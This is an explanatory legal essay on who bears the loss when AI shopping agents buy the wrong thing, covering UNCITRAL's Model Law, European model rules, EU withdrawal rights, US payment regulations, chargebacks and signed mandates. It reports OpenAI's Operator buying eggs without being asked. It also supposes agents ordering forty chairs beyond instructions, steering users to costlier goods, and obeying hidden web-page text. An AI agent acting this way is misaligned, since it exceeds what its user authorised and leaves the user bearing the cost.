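
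With an AI agent, the answer depends on what counts as its programming. If it is the code and the model's weights, the exception would almost never apply, because the computer nearly always processes these correctly, even when the agent orders forty chairs. If it is the user's instruction, the agent would fail to execute its programming whenever it disobeyed, and dealers would bear the loss from every order that exceeded a limit they could not see. A court might instead use the provider's description of what the agent should do, but "helps you find and buy products" is a poor standard for deciding whether a particular purchase was a malfunction.

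A consumer may also not have programmed the agent. The provider built it for millions of customers, and whether it acted on behalf of any one of them is debatable. If it did not, the rule on automated messages does not attribute the order to the buyer, whether or not the agent malfunctioned. The dealer would have to rely on the statute's other grounds, which cover messages that a person sends directly or through someone with authority, or on another rule such as South Africa's presumption that users are bound.

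Proof is also harder. The buyer of a conventional system can ask an engineer to compare the code with what happened. A consumer with a shopping agent would need records that the provider usually holds, and those records may show what the agent did without showing why. The buyer would have to keep the $295 chair under nearly any interpretation, since the agent followed the instruction it received.

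### Proposals for change

The most prominent American proposal leaves these questions open. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would let consumers authorise AI agents to use large online platforms for them. According to a summary of the earlier draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the agents must act in their users' best interests. The bill would require providers to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Users could not waive these duties, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce them.

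These duties would cover some deviations that section 10 does not. If the agent chose the $295 chair because its provider had an arrangement with the seller, the provider could face a penalty for self-dealing. But the bill has no rule for when an agent binds its user, or for how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss from an unauthorised purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

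The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted UETA, has not taken up the subject. Its *Study Committees* lists projects on state governments' use of AI and on payment fraud, but none on UETA or contracts made by AI agents. The seven committees in its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) deal with other subjects, such as forged property deeds and pet ownership after divorce. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) describes the four acts approved in July, none of which amends UETA.

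Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems*, which Greenwood leads, starts from the hypothesis that UETA, E-SIGN and related law can already deal with many of the main problems. That is plausible for attribution, where the rule is broad and fairly clear. It is less convincing for errors, since even supporters of the existing law disagree about whether section 10 covers the most common case. A short amendment could settle whether an individual can cancel a mistake made by their own agent, and whether the seller can then recover its costs from the provider.

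Other countries have newer models to copy. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted a model law on digital trade to replace its 2002 model on electronic transactions. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the new law is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's more recent texts, including the 2024 model law on automated contracting. UNCITRAL (2026) has also discussed combining its electronic commerce texts into one, an idea that came up during its work on AI and automated contracts.

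## The UNCITRAL Model Law and the European model rules for digital assistants

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 with AI systems in mind, as well as the stock-control computers and website checkouts for which UETA was written. The UN General Assembly resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), adopted without a vote that December, recommends the text to every state.

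The Model Law attributes an agent's order to the person who uses the agent. It also offers legislatures an optional rule that would release the user from some orders that the other side should have known were unintended. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics that drafts proposals for legislators, has since written rules that would protect consumers even when the seller had no reason to suspect that an order was unintended. Neither text binds anyone until a legislature enacts it. For now, European consumers get more help from their ordinary right to return goods bought online.

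### The person who uses the system

The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review each step, whether or not the system is deterministic. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that software has a will of its own.

Article 7 lets the parties settle attribution themselves. A purchasing platform's rules might provide, for example, that an order counts as a customer's only if it carries the customer's security code. Without an agreed procedure, the order is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not enough to defeat attribution under Article 7, so an order for forty chairs can still be attributed to a buyer who used her agent to buy one.

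When it is unclear who the user is, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the order. UNCITRAL lists five factors that may matter:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the particular action
- who benefits from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade customs and the parties' past dealings

For a consumer with a shopping agent, the factors conflict. The company that offers the agent deployed it and controls most of its settings, but the consumer chose the task and receives the chair. She is still more likely to be the user, because the purchase serves her purpose, not the company's. This holds even if she did not know what the agent was doing at each step.

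The answer could change if the company, like a buying service staffed by people, takes customers' requests and runs the agent itself. Article 7 might then attribute the order to the company, and the law of agency would determine whether the order binds the customer. A customer who had asked for one chair could then argue that the company exceeded its authority, an argument that DeMott denies to people who use software as their own tool.

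The drafters also considered a rule on state of mind, since contract law often depends on what a party intended or knew. One suggestion was to infer intent or knowledge from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it, which is close to what the majority did in Quoine. They dropped the idea because legal requirements about knowledge vary so much, and left the question to judges. The omission makes the Model Law easier to fit into different legal systems, but it causes a problem in Article 8, which depends on what the other party knew.

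### Article 8, element by element

Under Article 8, a business generally bears the risk of what its automated systems do. However, the counterparty may not rely on a system's action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew or should have known that the business did not expect it.

An "action" here is an output that someone might want to rely on, such as an offer, an acceptance or a single contract term. The exception applies whatever caused the surprise, including programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, and even if the system worked as designed. It would therefore apply to an order caused by hidden text on a web page as well as to one caused by a bug. It does not apply to a person's own typing error, which Article 14 of the 2005 Convention covers.

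Whether the user could have expected the action is judged objectively, as of the moment the system acted. Relevant circumstances include the type of transaction and the parties' usual dealings. The user's information about the system may also count, though UNCITRAL accepts that users may not understand it. One participant in the negotiations described an action as unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had they known of the action from the outset.

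The counterparty's knowledge can be actual or constructive, and it must concern what the user expected. A dealer who realises that a customer cannot have meant to order forty chairs therefore does not need to know what went wrong with the customer's software.

If the user proves all this, the dealer cannot claim that a contract exists, or that a disputed term is part of it. The article does not specify who pays for shipping the chairs back, how quickly the buyer must complain, or who bears the burden of proof, so national law has to supply these rules.

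The parties can also agree to allocate the risk differently. A trading platform's rule that reverses erroneous trades would remain effective, and so would a term that made the user bear the risk of every unexpected action by the agent, unless other law prohibited it.

All of Article 8 is optional because delegates disagreed about whether it was needed. Some thought the existing law of mistake was sufficient and worried that a new rule would interfere with it. Their worry had some basis, because Article 8 treats automated orders differently from other orders. In Singapore, a buyer who types 40 instead of 1 in an email has to show that the dealer actually knew of the mistake or behaved unconscionably. Under Article 8, a buyer whose agent made the same mistake would only have to show that the dealer should have known. UNCITRAL acknowledges that this departs from its usual policy of applying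 the same law whatever medium the parties use.

### Quoine and the chairs under Article 8

Article 8 does not require a mistake about a term, so it would have removed one obstacle in Quoine, where the borrowers who paid about 250 times the market price for ether had no remedy at common law because they had made no such mistake. The borrowers would need to show that they could not reasonably have expected the purchases, and Pulsar had never contemplated trading at such prices. B2C2 could reply that an order to buy at the best available price accepts whatever that price is, but hardly any borrower would have agreed in advance to a price of 10 bitcoin.

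It is harder to say whether B2C2 should have known, because Article 8 does not specify when the counterparty must have known. If a court judged B2C2's knowledge as of when Maxime Boonen set his fallback price, B2C2 would probably win again. If it asked what a reasonable trader would have realised when the trades took place, Quoine would have the better case, as it did in Mance's dissent.

The wording might even allow a later date. Article 8 prevents a party from *relying* on an action, and B2C2 relied on the trades when it sued, long after Boonen had emailed Quoine about a database breakdown. That reading would be dangerous for market makers, who may resell what they bought within seconds and discover the error the next morning. Using the time of the action for both parties is more natural, because the guide already uses it to judge what the user could have expected.

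B2C2 could also have relied on the exchange's terms, which made completed trades irreversible. UNCITRAL recognises a platform's rules as an agreed framework if both users have assented to them, so a court could decide that the traders had agreed to exclude Article 8. Quoine would then have lost because of its own terms, as it did in Singapore.

The buyer who asked for one chair could hardly have expected forty. Whether the dealer should have realised this depends on much the same evidence as in the law of mistake, such as the delivery address and the customer's past orders. The buyer benefits because she would not have to prove that the dealer behaved badly.

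The claim of the buyer of the $295 chair would ordinarily fail. The purchase was within her limit, the seller saw nothing unusual, and a $55 difference does not make the terms fundamentally different.

She would have a better argument if the seller had planted text on its page to make shopping agents ignore cheaper chairs, because the seller would then know that its customers did not expect the result. She could also say that she would have refused this contract and bought the other chair. A court might answer that every shopper sometimes overpays, but Article 8 gives her an argument that the law of mistake does not.

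### When the dealer also uses an agent

The Model Law has no rule on whose knowledge counts when the dealer's own sales agent accepts the order for forty chairs and no employee sees it.

A court could follow Quoine and look at what the people who programmed or ran the sales agent knew. But Article 8 also covers constructive knowledge, so the court could instead ask what a reasonable dealer would have realised from the information in its system.

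The dealer's best reply is that the guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation", and in the dealer's situation software processed thousands of orders that no person read. But if this reply succeeded, a dealer could avoid constructive knowledge by automating its sales, and Article 8 would not protect buyers in the transactions between agents where they may need it most.

Other parts of the Model Law also count against the dealer. Article 3 directs courts to fill gaps using the text's underlying principles, including the principle that automation alone should not change how the law treats a transaction. Article 10 prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system. Neither provision settles the question, particularly since the drafters deliberately left state of mind to national law, but together they support treating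 the dealer as if a clerk had read the order.

Software may also detect errors that a clerk would miss. If the dealer's system flags an order as a probable error after comparing it with a million others, the dealer should not be able to argue that no human would have spotted the problem. A reasonable dealer with that warning in its records would have asked the customer. But it would go too far to treat a dealer as knowing every pattern that a more powerful model could have found in its data.

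### Users who know that agents make mistakes

A dealer could also argue that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes, so no error by one is ever unexpected. But according to UNCITRAL, Article 8 is mainly about non-deterministic AI systems, which are distinguished by their unpredictability. The dealer's argument would defeat the article's purpose by excluding those systems. The text also refers to "the action", so the better question is whether the buyer could have expected this particular order.

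The argument is stronger when the errors are frequent and the user knows about them. Suppose a firm places 1,000 orders a month through an agent, and its tests show that the agent gets the quantity wrong in one order out of fifty. The firm should expect about 20 wrong orders a month, even though it cannot predict which ones. It could add a check on quantities, and it would be unfair to let it save that expense and return the unwanted goods to its suppliers. A consumer who has used an agent a few times without trouble has less reason to expect an error. But if the agent orders forty chairs by mistake and she uses it again with the same settings, the next such order will be much harder to call unexpected.

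This gives firms a reason not to test their agents, because the results can be used as evidence against them. The objective standard reduces this problem. A court can ask what a reasonable firm of that size would have found out, so a firm does not automatically gain by avoiding tests.

Knowledge of frequent errors can also hurt the dealer. If it is well known in the furniture trade that shopping agents sometimes inflate quantities, a dealer has more reason to question an order for forty chairs from a private house. The buyer will find it harder to say the error surprised her, but easier to show that the dealer should have known about it.

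### The European rules for consumers' assistants

Less depends on the seller under the European Law Institute (ELI) rules. The institute's members adopted them on 15 April 2025, and *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes a text of 25 articles in five chapters. It calls AI shopping agents and similar tools "digital assistants". *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* lists observers from the European Commission, UNCITRAL, and consumer and retailer groups.

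The European model rules distinguish two contracts. In Contract I, a supplier provides the assistant to the consumer, perhaps as part of a device. In Contract II, the consumer uses the assistant to buy something from a business. The distinction is helpful because the company that can prevent an error is often a party only to Contract I and not to the unwanted purchase, which is Contract II.

The rules treat the assistant as a tool, so its actions normally bind the consumer. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), a summary of a public discussion with one of the drafters, explains the main exception, Article 22. The assistant's action might not count as the consumer's if it deviates from reasonable expectations, for example because the assistant malfunctioned or overreached.

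If a consumer asked for one chair and the assistant ordered forty, the consumer would have a strong case for the exception. Unlike Article 8 of the Model Law, the test as the institute describes it depends on expectations about the assistant, not on what the seller knew. A dealer that filled the order in good faith could therefore lose the sale. The purchase of the $295 chair would probably still bind the consumer, because a reasonable person does not expect an assistant to find the best price every time.

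Article 6 is meant to prevent unwanted purchases by requiring the supplier to build in one of two checks. Under a confirmation model, the assistant waits for the consumer's approval before it buys. Under an objection model, it notifies the consumer of the planned purchase and goes ahead unless the consumer objects. Consumers can also opt out entirely, presumably giving up these checks for speed. A consumer who opted out, or who ignored a notice about forty chairs, would find it harder to claim later that the order was outside reasonable expectations.

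Suppliers also have duties under Articles 12 and 15, which deal with conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. If the assistant had chosen the $295 chair because the assistant's supplier had an arrangement with the seller, these duties would matter more to the buyer than a confirmation screen. Her complaint would be against the supplier, and the sale would probably stand. Some existing European law also supports a complaint against the supplier. The slides *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023), by Christian Twigg-Flesner, who helped draft the rules, treat an assistant's unexpected decision as a possible defect in what the supplier provided, and leave questions of mistake to national law.

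At the institute's discussion, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, doubted that the rules really treat assistants as tools, since several provisions resemble agency law. She also worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The two criticisms are connected, because Article 22 limits what binds the consumer, much as agency law limits what binds a principal, but the seller seems to get no equivalent of apparent authority.

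The seller may instead have a claim against the assistant's supplier, because the rules include a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties. If that claim succeeded, the supplier would bear the cost of shipping forty unwanted chairs. Participants in the discussion raised the argument that suppliers are best able to prevent such orders, calling them the "best risk avoiders". The claim helps only if the seller can identify the supplier, prove its case and collect the money.

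Tang thought some of the suppliers' liabilities might be too heavy and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a senior official in the European Commission's justice department, also thought some provisions went too far. The institute replies that the obligations vary with the size of the business.

### Fourteen days to send it back

European consumers can often cancel an AI agent's unwanted purchase without relying on a rule about AI. The European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)* lets a consumer withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the consumer usually pays to return the goods. The seller's terms cannot remove this right.

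For a consumer whose agent bought forty chairs, this is much better than having to prove what the dealer knew. If return postage costs $15 per chair, she loses $600 instead of the $3,900 she would lose by keeping one chair and reselling the rest. The dealer loses the cost of the original delivery and has to restock the chairs, even if the order looked normal.

The right also covers the $295 chair, which almost none of the rules on mistakes would help her return. She would save $55 by buying the $240 chair instead and spend $15 on postage, so she would gain $40. But she would have to discover the $240 chair within two weeks, and many people would decide that $40 was not worth the trouble.

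The right of withdrawal does not apply to custom-made or quickly perishable goods, hotel bookings for particular dates, passenger transport, or things whose price depends on financial markets. If an assistant booked a flight to Japan instead of ordering cheesecake ingredients, its user would have no right of withdrawal. Sales at public auctions are also excluded, but the directive defines these as auctions that consumers attend, or could attend, in person, so this exception does not cover purchases on ordinary online bidding sites.

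Businesses do not have this right. If the forty chairs were for a company, the company would have to rely on the law of mistake or on its contract with the dealer.

### Draft terms for businesses

The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting contract terms that businesses could adopt without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft from May 2026, which the institute has not approved. It is meant for pairs of firms that trade regularly, which could put the terms in a framework agreement, and for online marketplaces, which could include them in the terms that all their users accept.

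Under the draft, the user of an agent would normally bear the legal effects of the agent's orders, except for "unexpected outcomes". The draft offers three definitions of that phrase, which give different results for the two chair orders.

| What makes an outcome unexpected | Forty chairs | One chair at $295 |
|---|---|---|
| It is outside the limits or purposes in the parties' contract | Unexpected if the contract sets a lower maximum | Expected |
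| The parties could not reasonably have expected it from this kind of system | Probably unexpected, unless such errors are common | Expected |
| It deviates from the limits or objectives that the user gave the agent | Unexpected, because the user asked for one | Expected if the user set only a $300 limit, but unexpected if the user asked for the cheapest suitable chair |

None of these definitions depends on whether the dealer knew or should have known of the error. A dealer that accepted the definition based on the user's settings would take a serious risk, because it could lose a sale over an instruction it never saw. The draft reduces this risk by making users promise that their agents' settings match the limits in the contract. The definition based on the contract is safer for the dealer, since both sides can read the limits in advance and the dealer can program its system to reject orders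 that exceed them.

The firms must also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. In one version, the order has no effect on the user. In another, the user must object promptly, and the two firms then review the order together and may agree to cancel it. This second version leaves the user in a weak position if the dealer refuses to cancel.

A further version lets the user reject or keep the order, provided the user gives prompt notice. That choice could be valuable to the user when prices move quickly. If an agent mistakenly orders forty tonnes of copper, the user could keep the copper if its price has risen or reject it if the price has fallen, while the dealer has to wait for the decision. The remaining version is clearer about silence, because a user that doesn't object promptly stays bound.

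The parties can also restrict which agents they allow by naming particular systems or setting technical requirements. Under the strictest option, a firm that used an unapproved agent would bear the effects of all the agent's actions, compensate the other firm for any resulting losses, and lose the right to plead that an outcome was unexpected. This gives the buyer's firm a strong reason to use an agent that the dealer has accepted, but it may also favour the largest providers if dealers approve only well-known products.

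These terms affect only the parties who agree to them. If the dealer's supplier has made forty chairs specially, the supplier's rights depend on its own contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also warn that the terms would need changes before businesses could use them with consumers, because EU law restricts unfair terms in consumer contracts. The European Law Institute's project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, includes this consumer work and runs until March 2027.

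### What is already law

The right of withdrawal is law throughout the EU. Many countries also have statutes that recognise contracts made by automated systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, under which a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the automated system did. Article 5 of the Model Law contains a similar rule. But these validity rules do not settle what happens when an agent orders forty chairs by mistake.

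When UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law, the 2005 Convention, which includes a rule on input errors, was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had enacted the Convention's main provisions. There is no clear sign yet that any state has enacted the Model Law itself. Kern, who examines whether lawmakers and businesses should adopt it, argues that international trade needs more uniform rules because UNCITRAL's earlier texts do not deal with autonomous actions by AI. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner expect legislation to take time because legislators have other priorities.

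The Commonwealth's 2025 model law may encourage Commonwealth members to adopt the text, but it too is only a model. Slaw points out that Canada has not adopted any UNCITRAL model law since the first one on electronic commerce. UNCITRAL (2026) describes the adoption of its electronic commerce texts as uneven. Its secretariat has outlined a combined text that would let states enact the automated contracting provisions together with the older ones.

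The consumer rules are also a proposal. The EU is planning a Digital Fairness Act to update its consumer law, which would be an obvious place for rules on assistants. But *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concentrates on general principles, digital contracts and subscriptions, children, addictive design and personalisation, and digital assistants are not a separate topic.

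## Consumer payments in the United States when an AI agent buys the wrong thing

In February 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he logged Operator in to his grocery delivery accounts so it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, service and priority fees, a tip and a bag charge brought the total to $31.43. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, and he learned of the purchase from an alert sent by his credit card app.

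Riedl and Desai describe this purchase, which was charged to Fowler's card. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake by not asking before it bought anything, and promised stricter confirmation. The column mentions no refund.

For a buyer like Fowler, payment law matters as much as contract law. Contract law determines whether the seller can keep the sale. Under payment law, if the customer did not authorise the payment, the bank or card company usually has to bear most of the loss, at least at first. The United States has one set of rules for debit cards and bank transfers and another for credit cards.

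### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose when somebody takes money from their accounts without permission. Under Regulation E, which sets out the details, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50 (eCFR, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*). A customer who reports later can owe up to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a bank statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, the customer can also owe the full amount of any later transfers that the bank proves an earlier report would have prevented.

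These limits apply only if the transfer was unauthorised. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit.

The definition makes an exception for anyone to whom the consumer has given an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. If a consumer lends a debit card to a relative who spends more than they agreed, the consumer is "fully liable" for the relative's transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the relative may no longer make them.

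Software does not fit this wording neatly, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. If an AI agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorised and the consumer bears the loss. If the company behind the agent initiated the transfer, the consumer still bears the loss, because the consumer had furnished that company with the access device and the exception applies.

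Lawyers disagree about how firm this conclusion is. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats the matter as largely settled against the customer, whether the customer gave the credentials to a human or an AI. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the main trade association for US retail banks, calls the exception a "trap" for consumers but considers its application to AI agents unclear. It also notes that the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

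Lande (2026), writing for banks in *New Reg E Liability*, suggests that a customer could claim fraud. The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud. A customer might say that she gave the agent her card number only because its provider promised that the agent would never order 260 of the same item. That claim would be hard to make if the provider believed its promise, but easier if it knew that its safeguards often failed.

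Card networks have started issuing digital credentials for use by a particular agent, which may give consumers a better argument. If the bank or network supplied the credential, the customer could say that she never furnished an access device to anyone. The bank would answer that it acted at her request.

Suppose the woman who works from home gives her agent a debit card to buy one chair, and it buys forty, taking $11,200 from her account. The agent had no actual authority to buy the other thirty-nine, but the bank probably owes her nothing because she gave the agent the card. She can tell the bank to refuse the agent's future payments. To recover money from this purchase, she has to return the chairs, persuade the dealer to cancel the sale, or resell them at a loss of about $3,900. If the agent had instead bought one chair for $295, the payment would have been fully authorised, because she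 had allowed it to spend that much.

Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not protect a company whose AI agent buys the wrong thing. According to Goodwin, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

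### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z give credit card users similar protection but apply a different test. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use is unauthorised if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. A cardholder can owe at most $50 for unauthorised use. The cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority places an internet order using only the details printed on the card.

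This test is harder on cardholders than a test of actual authority alone because it includes apparent authority, which depends on what the seller could reasonably believe from the cardholder's conduct. State law determines whether apparent authority exists. Under the commentary, a cardholder who gives someone a card and lets them make purchases is also liable for purchases that exceed the permission given, unless the cardholder has already told the card company to stop accepting that person's purchases.

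The buyer of the forty chairs would probably lose under this rule, if it applies to software at all. She gave the agent her card and let it make a purchase, and it exceeded her instructions. She would owe the full $11,200, whereas she would owe $50 or nothing if a court found the purchase unauthorised. The buyer of the $295 chair has no claim, because her agent had actual authority.

Fowler had a better argument than either of them because Operator had not merely exceeded its authority to buy things. He had given it none. His card company could have replied that Instacart saw a logged-in customer with a saved card, that Fowler had created that appearance himself, and that he benefited by receiving the eggs. His position would have been weaker with a debit card, because the exception in Regulation E depends on whether he furnished the means of access, not on whether he allowed any spending.

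The two sets of rules may also differ when an outsider manipulates the agent. The debit commentary describes a fraudster who obtained the access device from the consumer. The credit commentary adds anyone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. If a swindler hides text on a web page that makes a shopping agent order from the swindler's store, the swindler never obtained the buyer's card but arguably initiated the purchase by fraud. The buyer would therefore have a good claim if the agent used a credit card, but might not if it used a debit card.

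### Disputes over the goods

Regulation Z offers two ways to contest a credit card purchase even if it was authorised. The first lets a cardholder withhold payment from the card issuer over a claim against the seller. The cardholder must first have tried in good faith to resolve the dispute with the seller. The purchase generally must exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of the cardholder's address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place. The right covers only the amount still owed on the purchase and does not extend to debit cards.

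This right creates no new claims against the seller. If the dealer should have realised that forty chairs were a mistake, and the law of mistake lets the buyer undo the sale, she can withhold the $11,200 from the card company instead of suing the dealer to recover it. If the dealer had no reason to suspect a mistake, she has no grounds to withhold it. The buyer of the $295 chair has no grounds to withhold payment either, even if the agent's provider steered her to it.

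The second way is to dispute the charge by claiming that the buyer did not accept the goods or that the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The buyer of the forty chairs could refuse the delivery and say she never accepted them, but the dealer would answer that it delivered exactly what the order specified. Goodwin warns merchants that people who simply dislike what their agents chose will be tempted to make these claims. So this may be the most promising route in practice for the buyer of the $295 chair, though her legal case is weak.

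### Chargebacks and the seller

The card company rarely bears the loss when a customer successfully disputes a payment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card) first refunds the customer. It can then pass the loss to the acquirer (the bank that handles the seller's card payments), which passes it to the seller. The seller can avoid the loss by producing enough evidence that the customer properly authorised the payment.

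The card networks' own rules go further than the statutes. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions. Their dispute rules also deal with missing deliveries, counterfeit goods and cancelled orders. The Consumer Bankers Association credits these promises with persuading people to trust cards. But the promises leave open whether an agent's purchase counts as unauthorised.

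Sellers have the most to lose if the rules favour the buyer. A dealer that filled the order for forty chairs in good faith could lose the payment and its freight costs because of an instruction it never saw. A seller with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose its payment processor. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers without good proof of authorisation to use their existing fraud tools to block AI agents, which would stop some bad orders but also turn away many good ones.

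The card networks have responded mainly by asking for better evidence. Visa requires a company that offers agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, apply limits that match it, and keep records. Mastercard issues a digital token that links a particular agent to a customer's account. According to Goodwin, following the network rules protects a company from the network's fines but not from claims by its own customers.

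Card networks have reassigned losses before. When cards acquired chips, the industry made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, and businesses upgraded (Wagman 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet*). Wagman says that no rule yet decides whether the user, the provider, the seller, the platform or the payment firm bears the loss when an agent exercises bad judgment. For debit cards, however, Regulation E most likely leaves the loss with the user. Wagman is right that no payment rule places it on the provider.

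### Signed mandates

A mandate is a signed digital record of what a user allowed an agent to buy or spend. The best-known system for creating mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Its Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, such as a price limit, preferred sellers, or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. Its Cart Mandate confirms that the user approved a particular purchase or that the agent made it within the earlier instructions. The cryptographic signature lets other companies check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it.

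Without a record that connects the charge to the task, each company holds only part of the evidence. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The agent may also be using a general permission that the customer approved weeks earlier, so the retailer sees nothing wrong.

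Luitel proposes giving each task a temporary reference number that appears in every company's records, and having the retailer check the user's limits at checkout. A retailer that checked those limits would refuse the shirt order. AP2 supplies some of the necessary evidence, but it does not determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone can retrieve them.

In the case of the forty chairs, a mandate for one chair at no more than $300 would prove that the agent exceeded its limit. That may not help a debit card user much, because Regulation E makes her liable even for transfers that exceed the authority she gave. The mandate is more useful if the dealer received it before the sale, because the dealer then could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to buy forty chairs, and should have known of the mistake. If the provider never sent the mandate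 to the dealer, the dealer's position is as strong as before.

A mandate can also be wrong. If the agent misreads the request and drafts a mandate for forty chairs, and the buyer signs it without checking it, her signature becomes evidence against her. Luitel therefore wants providers to also keep the buyer's original words, so that investigators can compare them with the mandate.

For the buyer of the $295 chair, the mandate only proves that she allowed the purchase. In Wagman's larger example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman proposes that mandates also record the buyer's priorities, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That would work for refunds, because whether a booking is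 refundable is easy to check. A buyer could also ask for the cheapest chair of equal quality, but then someone would have to decide whether the $240 chair was as good.

Official standards for consumers' agents are further off. The AI AGENT Act would direct the US standards institute, NIST, to find or develop ways to verify that a user authorised an agent. NIST's draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents that work inside organisations and leaves agents from outside for later.

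### Voluntary cover from American Express

In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from some of their agents' mistakes. Payments Dive reported that the company presented itself as the first among its peers to do so.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out terms for covering an AI agent's errors on credit cards that the company itself issues in the United States. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it a record, authenticated by the cardholder, of what the cardholder wanted. A covered error is a purchase that deviates from that record. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible, and the company would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused.

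Under these terms, if the record showed one chair, the buyer of the forty chairs would start a return, and American Express could cover whatever the dealer did not refund, perhaps including the postage. The buyer of the $295 chair would get nothing, because her purchase matched the record. Asking for the "best" chair under $300 would not have strengthened her claim, because American Express may reject claims that depend on subjective words and gives "best" as an example.

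The egg purchase shows another limit of the scheme, which protects people who authorised an agent to buy something. Fowler had authorised only a search, so Operator would have had no purchase instruction to send. American Express intends its registered agents to pay only after a cardholder approves a purchase. That should prevent this kind of mistake, unless an agent uses a card that the customer has already saved with a shop.

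American Express described this as a future benefit. It said that a list of registered agents and full terms would follow, and it reserved the right to change the terms at any time. By November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* was calling American Express the only card provider offering protection against agents' wrong purchases. The company's terms do not state whether it would absorb the cost or try to recover it from the seller or the agent's provider. If it absorbed the cost, it would have a reason to register only reliable agents.

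### Agent wallets

OpenAI has changed its approach to payments several times since the egg purchase. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that people could fill an Instacart basket and pay for it without leaving ChatGPT. Wagman reports that the company shelved its in-chat checkout early in 2026, then launched ChatGPT Wallet in November. The wallet lets OpenAI's agents pay merchants, but the user has to approve every purchase.

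That step would have shown Fowler a bill for $31.43 before he paid it. The safeguard is much stronger if the payment cannot go through without the user's approval than if it relies on the agent to ask, as Operator was supposed to do. But a user who taps "approve" on an order for forty chairs will find it almost impossible to call the payment unauthorised. OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve the user's ordinary card dispute rights.

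Wagman thinks the approval step will disappear, because an agent that needs permission for every purchase does little more than speed up checkout. OpenAI took no share of wallet purchases at launch, but if it or another wallet company later earned money from merchants, its agent might have a reason to choose the $295 chair.

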